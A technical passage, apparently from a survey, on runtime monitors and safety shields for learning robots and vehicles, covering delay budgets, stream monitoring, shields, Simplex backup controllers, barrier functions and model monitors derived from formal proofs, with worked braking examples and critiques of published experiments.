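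A later analysis of the full trace can find violations that no single reading proves. On the warehouse robot's route, the first measurement was compatible with a safe position only if the sensor's offset was positive, but a positive offset contradicted the fifth measurement. The robot must therefore have left its permitted area at some point, although the online monitor had raised no alarm. But the analysis is slow. It did not finish within an hour on a recorded car journey of about 5,500 events, so the researchers timed it on the first 200.

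Uncertain timestamps can make a verdict inconclusive in the same way. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) gives the example of an event that must occur between times 5 and 6. If the recorded interval for the event overlaps this window but extends to time 7, the verdict is inconclusive. At 2 m/s, a timing uncertainty of 20 milliseconds corresponds to an uncertainty of 4 cm in the vehicle's position, nearly as much as the sensing error.

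### The delay budget

A correct verdict also has to arrive in time. If a total delay τ passes between the moment a vehicle should start braking and the moment its brakes act, its stopping distance is

v · τ + v² / (2b),

where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration. At 2 m/s and 2 m/s², the second term is 1 metre. An extra delay of 50 milliseconds adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m to the first term. That uses up the entire margin of a policy that brakes 1.1 metres before the wall. If the agent is accelerating at 1 m/s² when the delay begins, the vehicle also gains speed, and the loss rises to about 0.15 m.

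The delay has four main parts. The vehicle may cross the critical distance just after a reading, so the monitor can lose up to a full sampling period before it has any evidence. Then it has to compute a verdict, the signal has to travel to the brakes, and the brakes have to build up force. The following worst-case figures are plausible for a small vehicle:

| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 2 m/s |
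|---|---|---|
| Sampling period | 100 ms | 0.20 m |
| Computation | 5 ms | 0.01 m |
| Communication | 10 ms | 0.02 m |
| Brake actuator | 50 ms | 0.10 m |
| Total | 165 ms | 0.33 m |

To stay 0.3 m from the wall, the monitor must trigger braking at a measured distance of 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.33 + 1.00 = 1.68 m, the sum of the limit, the sensing error, the distance travelled during the delay and the braking distance. If the sensor delivered 100 readings a second instead of ten, 1.50 m would be enough. A faster processor would reduce the distance by at most 1 cm. A wireless link that takes 100 milliseconds instead of 10 would add 18 cm. Monitors that override actions reserve the distance between the braking point and the limit as a buffer zone.

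The budget needs worst-case values, because an average delay does not show the rare late message. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes the delay of observations as a constant but unknown latency plus a jitter that varies between observations. A constant latency shifts all timestamps equally, so it does not change the time between two events.

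### Fixing memory and running time in advance

The computation entry in the budget is valid only if the monitor can never take longer or run out of memory. RTLola, the language behind the helicopter's monitor, is designed for this. Engineers describe how input streams, such as sensor readings, turn into output streams and alarms, which the language calls triggers. Following the pattern in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), a specification for a vehicle that never exceeds 2 m/s could look like this:

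```
input distance: Float
output closer := distance.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: distance) > distance
trigger closer && distance < 1.68 "Brake now"
trigger @10Hz distance.aggregate(over: 300ms, using: count) = 0 "No readings"
```

The second line compares each reading with the one before, and the third raises an alarm if the vehicle is approaching the wall and is too close to it. Before the monitor runs, RTLola builds a graph of which streams use which others. How far back the equations read a stream determines how many of its past values the monitor must store. In this example, it stores only the previous distance. The graph also fixes the order of the calculations, and RTLola rejects circular definitions, in which streams depend on each other's current values. Every new reading therefore triggers the same short list of calculations, whose longest running time engineers can determine in advance.

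The memory needed for a time window is harder to bound, because any number of readings might arrive within it. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that RTLola rejects properties that would force the monitor to store every arrival time, and instead offers approximations that use constant memory. The window in the last line moves in steps of a tenth of a second, so three counters are enough.

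The last line also shows why a monitor needs its own clock. A trigger that responds only to new readings does not run when the sensor stops sending them, so the monitor needs a trigger that runs at a fixed rate to report the loss. The fixed rate adds delay, however. Several of the helicopter's sensor checks run once per second, which is adequate for a deteriorating satellite signal, but the vehicle would travel 2 metres in that time. The helicopter's monitor also could not report the result of a fixed-rate check until the next data arrived.

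The resulting monitors are small. Baumeister and colleagues divided the helicopter's specification into three parts, none of which needed more than 600 bytes of memory or about 2.1 watts at peak load. *Statically-Analyzed Stream Monitoring for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2022) reports a successful test flight with RTLola on an autonomous aircraft of the German Aerospace Center. The aircraft was not learning, but policy updates would not change the memory and power figures.

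The bound weakens when the number of things to watch is unknown. A monitor that tracks every nearby aircraft, for example, needs a set of streams for each one. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) adds rules for creating and closing such streams during operation, and checks in advance that no equation reads a stream that does not exist. These checks prevent crashes from invalid memory access, but total memory still depends on how many aircraft appear.

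### Estimating risk from incomplete observations

An error bar describes some uncertainties poorly. For example, a plane's camera may show a vehicle near the runway, but not whether the vehicle will cross before the plane lands. A hidden Markov model represents such a situation with states that the monitor cannot see, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor can use this model and the observations so far to calculate the risk of a violation within a given number of steps.

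The calculated risk is only as accurate as the transition probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate from data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any values within the intervals allow. Suppose a transition's interval starts at 0.1 to 0.9, with the weight of ten observations. If the system then leaves the state 90 times and takes this transition 27 times, the new interval runs from (10 × 0.1 + 27) / 100 = 0.28 to (10 × 0.9 + 27) / 100 = 0.36. If it had left only three times, once by this transition, the interval would run from 0.15 to 0.77. Rarely visited states keep wide intervals, so the monitor treats them as risky. To reduce the data needed, the learning procedure collects extra samples where the calculated risk is most uncertain.

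Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulated landings, a pursuit between two robots and a board game. In one version of the pursuit, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval model almost always erred on the side of caution. In another version, with about 2,000 states, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary model. The vehicle approaching the wall would travel 4 cm in 20 milliseconds, but the researchers had not optimised for speed. Size is a bigger obstacle than speed, since the largest landing problem, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours, and for the second largest the estimates of every method were far from the ideal.

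The monitor is guaranteed to be cautious only if the true probabilities lie within the intervals and the model contains all relevant state variables. When the researchers withheld some variables in the board game, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. Learning adds another difficulty, because the probabilities depend on both the machine and its policy. After a policy update, the vehicle may brake where it used to accelerate, and intervals learned from the old behaviour may no longer contain the new probabilities.

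### Learning and safety on the same board

Learning needs far more computing power than most monitors do, so some earlier systems that learned during operation sent data to a remote computer. In a forest or a disaster area, the wireless link may be slow or absent. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, run the whole system on a 30-watt computer carried by a four-legged robot. The learning agent runs on the computer's graphics processor. The backup controller and the monitor that switches between the agent and that controller run on the main processor, so slow learning steps do not delay the safety functions.

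| Component | Rate | Period | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimate | 500 Hz | 2 ms | 0.4 cm |
| Backup controller | 200 Hz | 5 ms | 1 cm |
| Visual features | 100 Hz | 10 ms | 2 cm |
| Learning agent | 20 Hz | 50 ms | 10 cm |

For comparison, the distances are those for the vehicle at the wall. If its backup controller had to wait for the learning agent's next step, the vehicle could use up the 10 cm margin before the controller acted.

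The monitor checks that the robot is at least 1.2 m from obstacles and that its body height is between 15 and 45 cm. If either condition fails, the backup controller takes over until the robot is back within the limits. The system stores the backup controller's actions and the learning agent's actions in separate replay buffers to keep a record of which one was in control. The agent learns from both buffers and receives a penalty whenever the backup controller is active.

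Cai and colleagues had the robot learn on a forest path with loose stones, and compared their system with three earlier ones over 20 trips each. With their system, the robot failed once, when it entered terrain it could not handle, and it never fell or collided. The other systems each failed on nine or ten trips, mostly because the robot lost its balance. The result shows that learning and safety functions can run together on a small computer in the field. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of dropping the remote link, because the systems also differed in how they learned and chose actions.

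Fast computation shortens the delay before the backup controller takes over but can't remove it, because the switch happens only after the robot has come closer than 1.2 m to an obstacle. Those 1.2 m therefore have to cover the remaining delay, the sensing error and the robot's stopping distance.

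## Monitors that override unsafe actions

The forest robot's backup controller takes over at a fixed distance of 1.2 m, regardless of the robot's speed. A monitor in the command path can be more exact by calculating, before each action reaches the motors, whether the machine could still stop afterwards.

### Room for one more action

Once the monitor has let an action through, it cannot intervene again until the next decision. For the vehicle at the wall, let d be the gap to the wall, v the speed, T the decision period of 0.1 s, A the highest acceleration of 1 m/s² and B the assumed braking of 2 m/s². If the vehicle accelerates fully for one period, it travels vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + AT)²/(2B). The monitor therefore allows full acceleration only if

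vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d.

At 2 m/s, the three terms are 0.2, 0.005 and 1.1025 m, so the vehicle needs a gap of about 1.31 m, plus an allowance for sensing error and for delays in computing and braking. A simpler monitor that only checked whether the vehicle would hit the wall within the next period would allow acceleration down to a gap of 0.205 m, which is far too short for it to stop.

To check a gentler command, the monitor puts the commanded acceleration in place of A, with a negative value for braking. Solving the inequality gives the highest acceleration it can allow at 2 m/s:

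| Gap to the wall | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.31 m | 1 m/s² (full acceleration) |
| 1.25 m | 0.47 m/s² |
| 1.20 m | 0 (constant speed) |
| 1.10 m | −0.98 m/s² |
| 1.00 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |
| below 1.00 m | no safe action |

Every allowed action leaves a gap at least as long as the braking distance, so full braking is still safe at the next decision and, by the same reasoning, at every later one. Engineers can derive such checks from formal proofs. A vehicle that starts with enough room never enters the situation in the last row, as long as its brakes deliver 2 m/s². If somebody pushes it into that situation, for instance to a gap of 0.9 m at 2 m/s, the monitor can only brake fully, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s.

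### Shields that list or correct actions

For machines with more complicated rules, a program can work out the allowed actions in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call the result a shield. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

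The program takes the rule in temporal logic and an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states that covers everything the surroundings might do after each action. It translates the rule into an automaton that enters an error state when a trace breaks the rule, and combines this automaton with the abstraction into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. In each round, an opponent picks any water level that the abstraction permits, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. The program finds the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game within these states. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank to 100.

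Engineers can place the shield before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe actions and leaves safe ones unchanged. The second placement also works with a frozen policy that was trained without a shield. The agent can submit several ranked actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with the abstraction could then make a violation unavoidable. They also prove that a safe action always remains, because the shield keeps the system in states from which the controller can avoid a violation. Both results depend on the abstraction. For example, if a tank leaks 3 litres per second and the abstraction doesn't allow for such a loss, the observed levels will contradict it. The construction then treats the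 safety requirement as met, so the shield allows every action from that point on. A monitor could detect the contradiction and report that the abstraction is wrong.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields only in simulation, on robots in grid worlds, a car circling a block, a submarine video game and the tank. The car's shield took two seconds to compute. With it, the car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

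Shields are harder to compute for physical machines. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains that a shield computed in advance has to store the safe actions for every reachable state, which is impractical in large environments. An online shield instead analyses only the next few steps while the machine is running. The version in the survey has no limit on its computing time, so it doesn't suit a machine that can't safely wait for an answer, such as a vehicle approaching a wall. A probabilistic shield accepts some risk, blocking an action only if the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. When positions and speeds vary continuously, no algorithm can compute the least restrictive enforcer for every system, so engineers have to simplify the dynamics or accept an enforcer that also blocks some safe actions.

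### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, engineers build one simple backup controller and calculate its safe set, the states from which it can keep the machine within its limits. They therefore do not need to find all the safe actions. As on the forest robot, a monitor switches between the learned controller and the backup. Here it switches to the backup when the state is about to leave the safe set, and returns to the learned controller once the state is well inside. Runtime assurance, as the approach is commonly called in aviation, extends this idea.

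The vehicle's backup controller brakes fully, and its safe set contains every combination of gap d and speed v with v²/(2B) ≤ d. A Simplex switch can therefore also use the braking inequality as its test. The monitor needs a model of the machine under the backup controller, but no model of the agent. A weaker backup controller makes the monitor restrict the agent more. If the vehicle's backup controller braked at only 1 m/s², the monitor would require a gap of 2.41 m instead of 1.31 m to allow full acceleration at 2 m/s. A switch also usually overrides several of the agent's decisions, while a shield can replace a single action. Outside the safe set, the backup controller can still act, but it is not guaranteed to keep the machine safe.

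In *Runtime Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025) criticise existing designs of this kind for using a fixed model in the backup controller. If the ground turns icy, the model may no longer fit, and the backup may fail when it is needed. They tested this on a simulated cart-pole, a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole, with friction outside the range used in training and added random disturbances. Simplex versions with a fixed backup left the safety limits from both starting points shown, while a version that updated its model stayed within them.

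### Barrier functions and predictive filters

A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the vehicle, h = d − v²/(2B) is the distance that would remain after full braking. A monitor can require that h shrinks by at most a fraction η per period:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(present state).

With η = 1, this is the braking inequality. A smaller η makes the monitor intervene earlier and more gently. At 2 m/s with a gap of 1.5 m, h is 0.5 m. The braking inequality would still allow full acceleration, but with η = 0.2 the vehicle has to brake at about 0.98 m/s² or more. The monitor usually chooses the permitted action closest to the agent's proposal.

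This calculation is fast, but someone first has to find a suitable function h for the machine. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses only affine functions (linear functions plus a constant). These are easy to compute, but they have to be overly conservative to remain safe. If h ignores the limits of the motors, there may also be no available action that meets the condition, so engineers have to plan a fallback.

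A predictive filter needs a model of the machine and a set of safe final states, such as standing still before the wall. For each proposed action, it looks for a plan of further actions that would bring the machine into that set within a fixed number of steps. If it finds one, it allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action for which such a plan exists. The vehicle's plan would be to brake fully for up to eleven periods, since stopping from 2.1 m/s takes 1.05 seconds. If the filter later fails to find a new plan in time, it can carry out the rest of the previous one, which remains safe if the model was accurate. The filter can allow more actions than a fixed backup controller would because it may find a safe plan that the backup controller would not use, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every decision.

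### A teacher that recomputes its goal

Few of these methods have overridden a learning agent on real hardware. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) describes one that has, which builds on Simplex and on the earlier system by Cao and colleagues. It consists of a learner, a teacher and a trigger. The learner is a reinforcement learning agent, and the teacher is a backup controller based on a physical model and designed only for safety. The trigger is the monitor that switches control of the robot between them. When the teacher is in control, the learner also trains on the teacher's actions.

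The state s lists the robot's deviations from its intended behavior, such as the difference between its actual and commanded speed. The safety limits require −c < C·s < c, where the matrix C selects the relevant quantities and c contains their limits. On the real robot, a four-legged Unitree A1, speed may deviate by at most 0.6 m/s and body height by at most 12 cm. The learner may act freely only within an inner set, where each limit is multiplied by a factor η below 1. The buffer between the inner set and the actual limits allows for the teacher's delays. With η = 0.6, the teacher takes over when the speed deviates by 0.36 m/s, which leaves 0.24 m/s before the limit.

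On each takeover, the teacher goes through the following steps:

1. It uses the latest sensor readings to update a linear model of the robot's motion.
2. It sets a new control goal χ·s, where s is the state that triggered the takeover and χ is a number between 0 and 1. With χ = 0.3 and a speed deviation of 0.36 m/s, the goal is a deviation of about 0.11 m/s.
3. It solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a control rule that steers towards this goal without exceeding the limits on state and command.
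4. It applies this rule until the robot is back in the inner set, and then the learner takes over again.

The goal is therefore always inside the inner set, but closer to the current state than the centre is. The teacher has a smaller correction to make, and its model only needs to be accurate in a small region around the goal, which the paper calls a patch.

The solver for step 3, written in C, took about 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on an Nvidia Jetson board of the kind that robots carry, and 150 on a Raspberry Pi. The robot's control period is 33 milliseconds, so on the Jetson the state can change for slightly more than one period before the new rule is ready. The buffer zone must also allow for this delay.

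Mao and colleagues prove that the teacher keeps the robot within its limits and returns it to the inner set if the size of the model mismatch stays below a constant κ throughout the patch. The mismatch is the part of the motion that the linear model does not describe. Nobody can guarantee this bound on unfamiliar ground, so at each step the teacher also checks it by predicting the new state from the previous one and comparing the prediction with the measurement. If the discrepancy exceeds the bound, the teacher adds a compensating command, which the proof does not include. The check assumes that the mismatch hardly changes from one step to the next, so the teacher reacts to a sudden kick only after the kick has moved the robot.

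Another problem is that the parameters listed for the real robot do not meet the conditions of the proof, so the case for the robot's safety rests on the experiments. The proof requires the patch to include the state at which the teacher takes over. With χ = 0.3, the goal lies at 18% of the limit, and the listed patch extends 30% of the limit to either side, so it ends at 48%, but the teacher takes over at 60%. Elsewhere, the appendix gives η as 0.3 instead of 0.6. This puts the takeover inside the patch but breaks another condition, because a quantity that must be below 0.49 comes to 0.77. The parameters for the paper's simulated cart-pole satisfy both conditions, so the robot's may contain a misprint.

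### What happened on the real robot

The learner first trained in a simulator at a commanded walking speed of 0.6 m/s. On the real robot, Mao and colleagues lowered the commanded speed to 0.35 m/s, and each learning episode lasted 15 seconds. They compared the full system, which includes the teacher, with two versions of a policy trained in the simulator with randomised delays and friction. One version ran on the robot unchanged, and the other kept learning there without a teacher. The full system stayed within the safety limits, but both of the other versions broke them. Randomised training was therefore not enough to keep this robot safe at first, even with further learning.

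To find out whether the learner had become safer itself, the researchers switched the teacher off in episode 1 and again in episode 20. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of learning, the learner behaved safely without the teacher. They also exposed the robot to disturbances that had not occurred during learning, in three combinations:

- random changes to the learner's commands, and a load of about 1.8 kg dropped on the robot's back;
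- random changes to the commands, a fault that interrupted the robot's computing or communication, and a kick;
- random changes to the commands, and a sudden push from the side.

The robot stayed within its limits each time. The paper documents these tests with videos and a plot, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many times they were repeated on hardware. If each combination ran once, three successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. The tests show that the teacher can catch a learning robot under rough treatment, but not how reliably.

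The experiment by Cao and colleagues adds little independent evidence because it used the same type of robot, speeds in simulation and reality, number of episodes (20) and three combinations of disturbances. Its speed limit was tighter, at 0.3 m/s instead of 0.6, and its height limit was looser, at 15 cm instead of 12. The teacher also stayed in control for a preset number of steps after each takeover. If that number is too small, the teacher may not bring the robot far enough back, and it ends up controlling the robot most of the time while the agent learns little about the task.

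### Six systems in a simulated wilderness

Mao and colleagues ran their broader comparison in a simulator with a different robot, the Unitree Go2. It had to pass four waypoints on ground that changed from flat to uneven, with trees, loose stones and unexpected ice. Here the learner started from scratch, and the researchers compared the systems after 4,500 episodes. The first two systems in the table had no backup controller. One used a reward that favoured stability, and the other also added a fixed linear controller's commands to the network's.

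| System | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability reward | 0 | fell | – | – |
| Stability reward and linear controller | 1 | collided | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | 2 | fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | collided | – | – |
| Teacher alone | 4 | finished | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | 4 | finished | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

Since the teacher also finished safely on its own, the comparison gives no evidence that learning made the robot safer. Learning did cut time by 18% and energy use by 19%. In a separate simulated test on stony ground, the teacher failed when its model stayed fixed and succeeded when it updated the model, which supports the criticism of fixed backup controllers. The table gives only one outcome for each system, so it cannot show how often the other systems would have finished.

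### A linear backup for an agent that chooses its own timing

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026) lets the agent choose both its command and the time until its next decision. Deciding less often reduces computation and communication, but it also gives the monitor fewer chances to intervene. If the vehicle's agent could choose a period of 0.4 s, the vehicle would need a gap of 2.32 m instead of 1.31 m to accelerate fully from 2 m/s.

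Their backup controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, which multiplies the measured state by a fixed matrix to obtain the command. Before each action, the monitor predicts a critical quantity q, such as the tilt of a pendulum, at the end of the chosen interval τ:

q + τ · (rate of change of q) + ½τ² · (predicted acceleration of q).

If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the monitor replaces the command with the backup controller's and switches to the shortest interval. The pendulum's threshold is a tilt of 8.6 degrees. At 10.5 degrees, the backup controller would need more torque than the motor can produce, so the threshold leaves a margin of 1.9 degrees.

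The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the backup controller never increases a weighted measure of total deviation from balance in a linear approximation of the machine. Their appendix explains that a single quantity, such as tilt, can still grow for a while even though the total shrinks. The paper reports zero violations "by construction" for the system with overrides, but this proof alone does not rule out the tilt exceeding its threshold.

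Haroon and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, on a pendulum, a cart-pole and two models of a quadrotor drone, leaving real machines to future work. The more detailed drone model, with 12 state variables, shows how a backup controller can itself be unsafe. At its shortest interval of 0.04 s, some deviations in the linear model grow by a factor of 1.19 per step under the backup controller, or nearly sixfold in ten steps. The learned policy never triggered an override in the tests, so this weakness had no effect there. But if the policy had made a serious mistake, the monitor would have switched the drone to a controller that could not stabilise it.

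### Do overrides make the agent too cautious?

A monitor, like a policy trained with randomised braking, can be too conservative. If it assumes braking of 1.5 m/s² when the brakes can achieve 2 m/s², it allows full acceleration only with 37 cm more room than necessary, and the agent can never try the late braking that would earn the highest reward. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that simplified models can make a system behave more conservatively.

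In simulation, overriding unsafe actions has mostly had small measured drawbacks. Shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in all four settings that Alshiekh and colleagues tried, and learned faster in most of them. The need for overrides also tends to fall as the agent learns. In the simulated cart-pole of Cao and colleagues, the teacher rarely intervened after about 15 episodes.

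Haroon and colleagues measured the effect most directly by training the same agent with and without overrides. If overrides made agents timid, the agent with overrides should have chosen shorter intervals between decisions. It chose longer ones on all three of the simpler machines:

| Machine | Average interval with overrides | Average interval without overrides | Share of decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
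| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.37% |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.04% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 1.96% |

An agent penalized for risky actions, with no overrides, chose intervals 21 to 52% shorter than the agent with overrides. It still exceeded the tilt threshold in 35% of steps on the quadrotor. A plausible explanation is that a penalty teaches the agent to stay away from the limit, while a monitor that catches unsafe intervals lets it try long ones with less risk.

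These figures are for the best version of each policy saved during training. At the end of training, the monitor overrode about 12% of decisions on both the cart-pole and the quadrotor, with large differences between training runs. An agent that keeps learning on a machine may go through periods of frequent overrides at any time. When the researchers fixed the pendulum agent's interval at 0.40 s, the monitor intervened in 80.6% of steps, and the backup controller did most of the balancing. Changes to the machine can also increase overrides, though by less. With 30% less mass, the cart-pole's average interval fell by 37%, and the monitor overrode about 14% of decisions.

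Little is known about how much these overrides reduce performance on hardware. Mao and colleagues do not report how often the teacher took over on the real robot. Cao and colleagues compared rewards on their robot over 20 episodes and found that it learned faster and more steadily with the teacher than without it. But their reward mainly measures how quickly the robot moves towards the centre of its safe region, which is also where the teacher steers it, so a robot that gave up speed or agility to be cautious could still score well.

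## Monitors that check whether the physical model still holds

The overrides described so far assume that the vehicle's brakes deliver 2 m/s². Suppose the floor in front of the wall is wet and they deliver only 1.4 m/s². The vehicle is 1.4 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the agent proposes full acceleration. The braking inequality requires a gap of 1.31 m, so the action passes. In the next tenth of a second the vehicle travels 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s. Even if it then brakes fully, it needs another 2.1²/(2 × 1.4) = 1.575 m to stop, or 1.78 m in total. That is 0.38 m more than the available distance, so it hits the wall at about 1 m/s.

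A model monitor checks for this kind of error by comparing the measured motion with the motion the safety calculation assumes. In the first period of braking, the speed falls by 0.14 m/s instead of the assumed 0.2 m/s, so the monitor can report after a tenth of a second that the brakes are too weak.

In this trial the report comes too late, when the vehicle is 0.99 m from the wall, needs 1.37 m to stop and is already braking as hard as it can. While it was accelerating, it moved exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor had nothing to report. Noise can delay the report further. If each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, the difference between two readings may be wrong by up to 0.4 m/s. The shortfall grows by 0.06 m/s per period, so it exceeds that error only after seven periods. By then the vehicle is 7 cm from the wall and still moving at 1.1 m/s.

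The same report would be useful if it came earlier. If the vehicle tests its brakes 3 m from the wall, it still has ample room to stop, even if the test takes the full seven periods. The action check can then continue with 1.4 m/s² and require a gap of 1.78 m for full acceleration. A model monitor can therefore prevent a collision only if the model's error shows up in the motion before the machine needs its backup controller.

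### From a proof to a monitor

A formal safety proof has to state its physical assumptions, so engineers can derive a model monitor from it. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, do this for hybrid models, which combine continuous motion with control decisions at separate moments. The statement to prove has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe.

It means that if the starting condition holds, the safety condition holds after any number of rounds of control and motion, for every choice the model allows. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model for a train that has to stop before a set point. The same model fits the vehicle at the wall. In the control part, the train either brakes or, if the braking inequality holds, accelerates. In the motion part, its speed changes at the chosen rate until the next decision. The proof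 needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and still holds after every round. For the vehicle, the safe set of its backup controller serves as the invariant.

ModelPlex turns the proven model into monitors. The controller monitor checks, before a command reaches the motors, whether the control part of the model permits it. For the vehicle, this is the braking inequality. The model monitor takes two consecutive measurements and checks whether any run of the model leads from the first to the second. Answering that question directly would mean solving differential equations while the machine moves, so a theorem prover reduces it to plain arithmetic beforehand. For the vehicle under full braking, the monitor would check

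v⁺ = v − B·t, d⁺ = d − v·t + B·t²/2 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T,

where the plus sign marks the later measurement and t is the time between the two.

Monitor conditions written by hand are easy to get wrong. For example, the model resets its clock at the start of each period, so a programmer might write a condition that requires t = 0, even though the clock has been running since the reset. Deriving the conditions by proof rules out such mistakes.

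Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the machine starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the model monitor, the machine is currently safe. When a pair fails, the proof no longer applies and a fail-safe action takes over, though the machine may already be unsafe by then. They therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether a deviation of limited size could break the invariant by the next decision. Engineers have to supply the limit. Without that limit, the fail-safe action is still the best response available, but it isn't guaranteed to work. The vehicle's fail-safe action is full braking, and the wet floor makes braking weaker.

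Real measurements never satisfy the model's equations exactly, so a monitor that required an exact match would raise constant false alarms. The remedy is to include sensor error and disturbances in the model and prove the wider model safe. The controller monitor can then accept only actions that would be safe with the weakest braking the model allows, even when the floor is dry.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) produce verified executable controllers from such models and test one with its monitors on commodity robotics hardware. The system's safety then depends on whether the physical environment fits the model, and the monitors check this at runtime.

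### Letting the agent leave the proven actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) puts both monitors around a learning agent. Its method, justified speculative control, first checks whether the most recent transition fits the model. If it does, the agent may choose only among the actions that the controller monitor permits; otherwise, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that the permitted actions were proven safe only under the model, and that when the model fails, an agent that learns from experience may find a better response than a controller designed for the wrong physics. They prove that every state the agent reaches is safe as long as the model is accurate.

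On the wet floor, this freedom could make things worse. As soon as the weak braking contradicts the model, the agent is free to accelerate, even though braking is still best. If it does accelerate, the motion fits the model again, and the controller monitor resumes with the wrong braking value. A fixed fail-safe action would have kept the brakes on. The freedom makes more sense when the fail-safe action has become harmful, for instance because damaged steering turns the vehicle the wrong way.

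Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control that had to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. In a second experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with 5% probability, which the model did not allow for.

| Training | Crashed | Lost the leading car | Followed steadily |
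|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, unmodelled shifts | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, unmodelled shifts | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented almost all crashes, even when the model was sometimes wrong. But the monitored policy followed the leading car steadily from fewer than 4% of the starting states, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well an agent can learn a task under such monitors. The agent used a simple table of values, and the paper leaves stronger learning algorithms to later work.

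They also tried rewarding the agent, whenever the model failed, for returning to states where the model fits. When shifts occurred in half of all steps, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Discarding models that observations contradict

An agent can start with several candidate models so that it does not lose all protection when one fails. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) give each candidate its own safety proof and monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the algorithm discards the candidates that the observed motion contradicts, which usually gives the agent more actions to choose from.

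Suppose the vehicle's candidate models assume braking of 2, 1.4 and 1.2 m/s². At first the vehicle must satisfy the most pessimistic model, so at 2 m/s it needs a gap of 2.04 m before it can accelerate fully. A short brake test on the wet floor rules out every candidate except 1.4 m/s², and the required gap falls to 1.78 m. A variant of the algorithm favours actions that are safe under all candidates and help to tell them apart. For the vehicle, that would mean testing the brakes early, which the single-model monitor did not do.

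Engineers can generate candidate models by changing an existing model, its controller and its proof together. One change adds a disturbance to the equations of motion. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle and makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle.

The safety theorem assumes that at least one of the initial candidate models is accurate. If oil on the floor reduced braking to 1 m/s², the first brake test would contradict all three of the vehicle's candidates. The published algorithm permits every action that is safe under all remaining models, so with no models left, it permits every action. An implementation therefore needs a separate rule for when no models remain, such as stopping the machine.

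Changing conditions create a similar problem. If the vehicle first brakes on a dry patch, the algorithm discards the two pessimistic candidates and no longer has the correct one when the floor becomes wet. In one simulated task, where a car crosses an intersection and then passes a pedestrian crossing, the algorithm restores the full set of candidates at the start of each subtask. It could also restore them before each of the vehicle's trials, but this would not help if the vehicle reached a wet patch halfway to the wall.

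In a simulated cruise control, Fulton and Platzer multiplied the car's acceleration by an unknown factor that could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control, and earned more reward. The experiment met the theorem's condition that one of the candidate models is right, so the comparison shows how much it helps to have several candidates in that case.

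### Bounds that tighten with measurements

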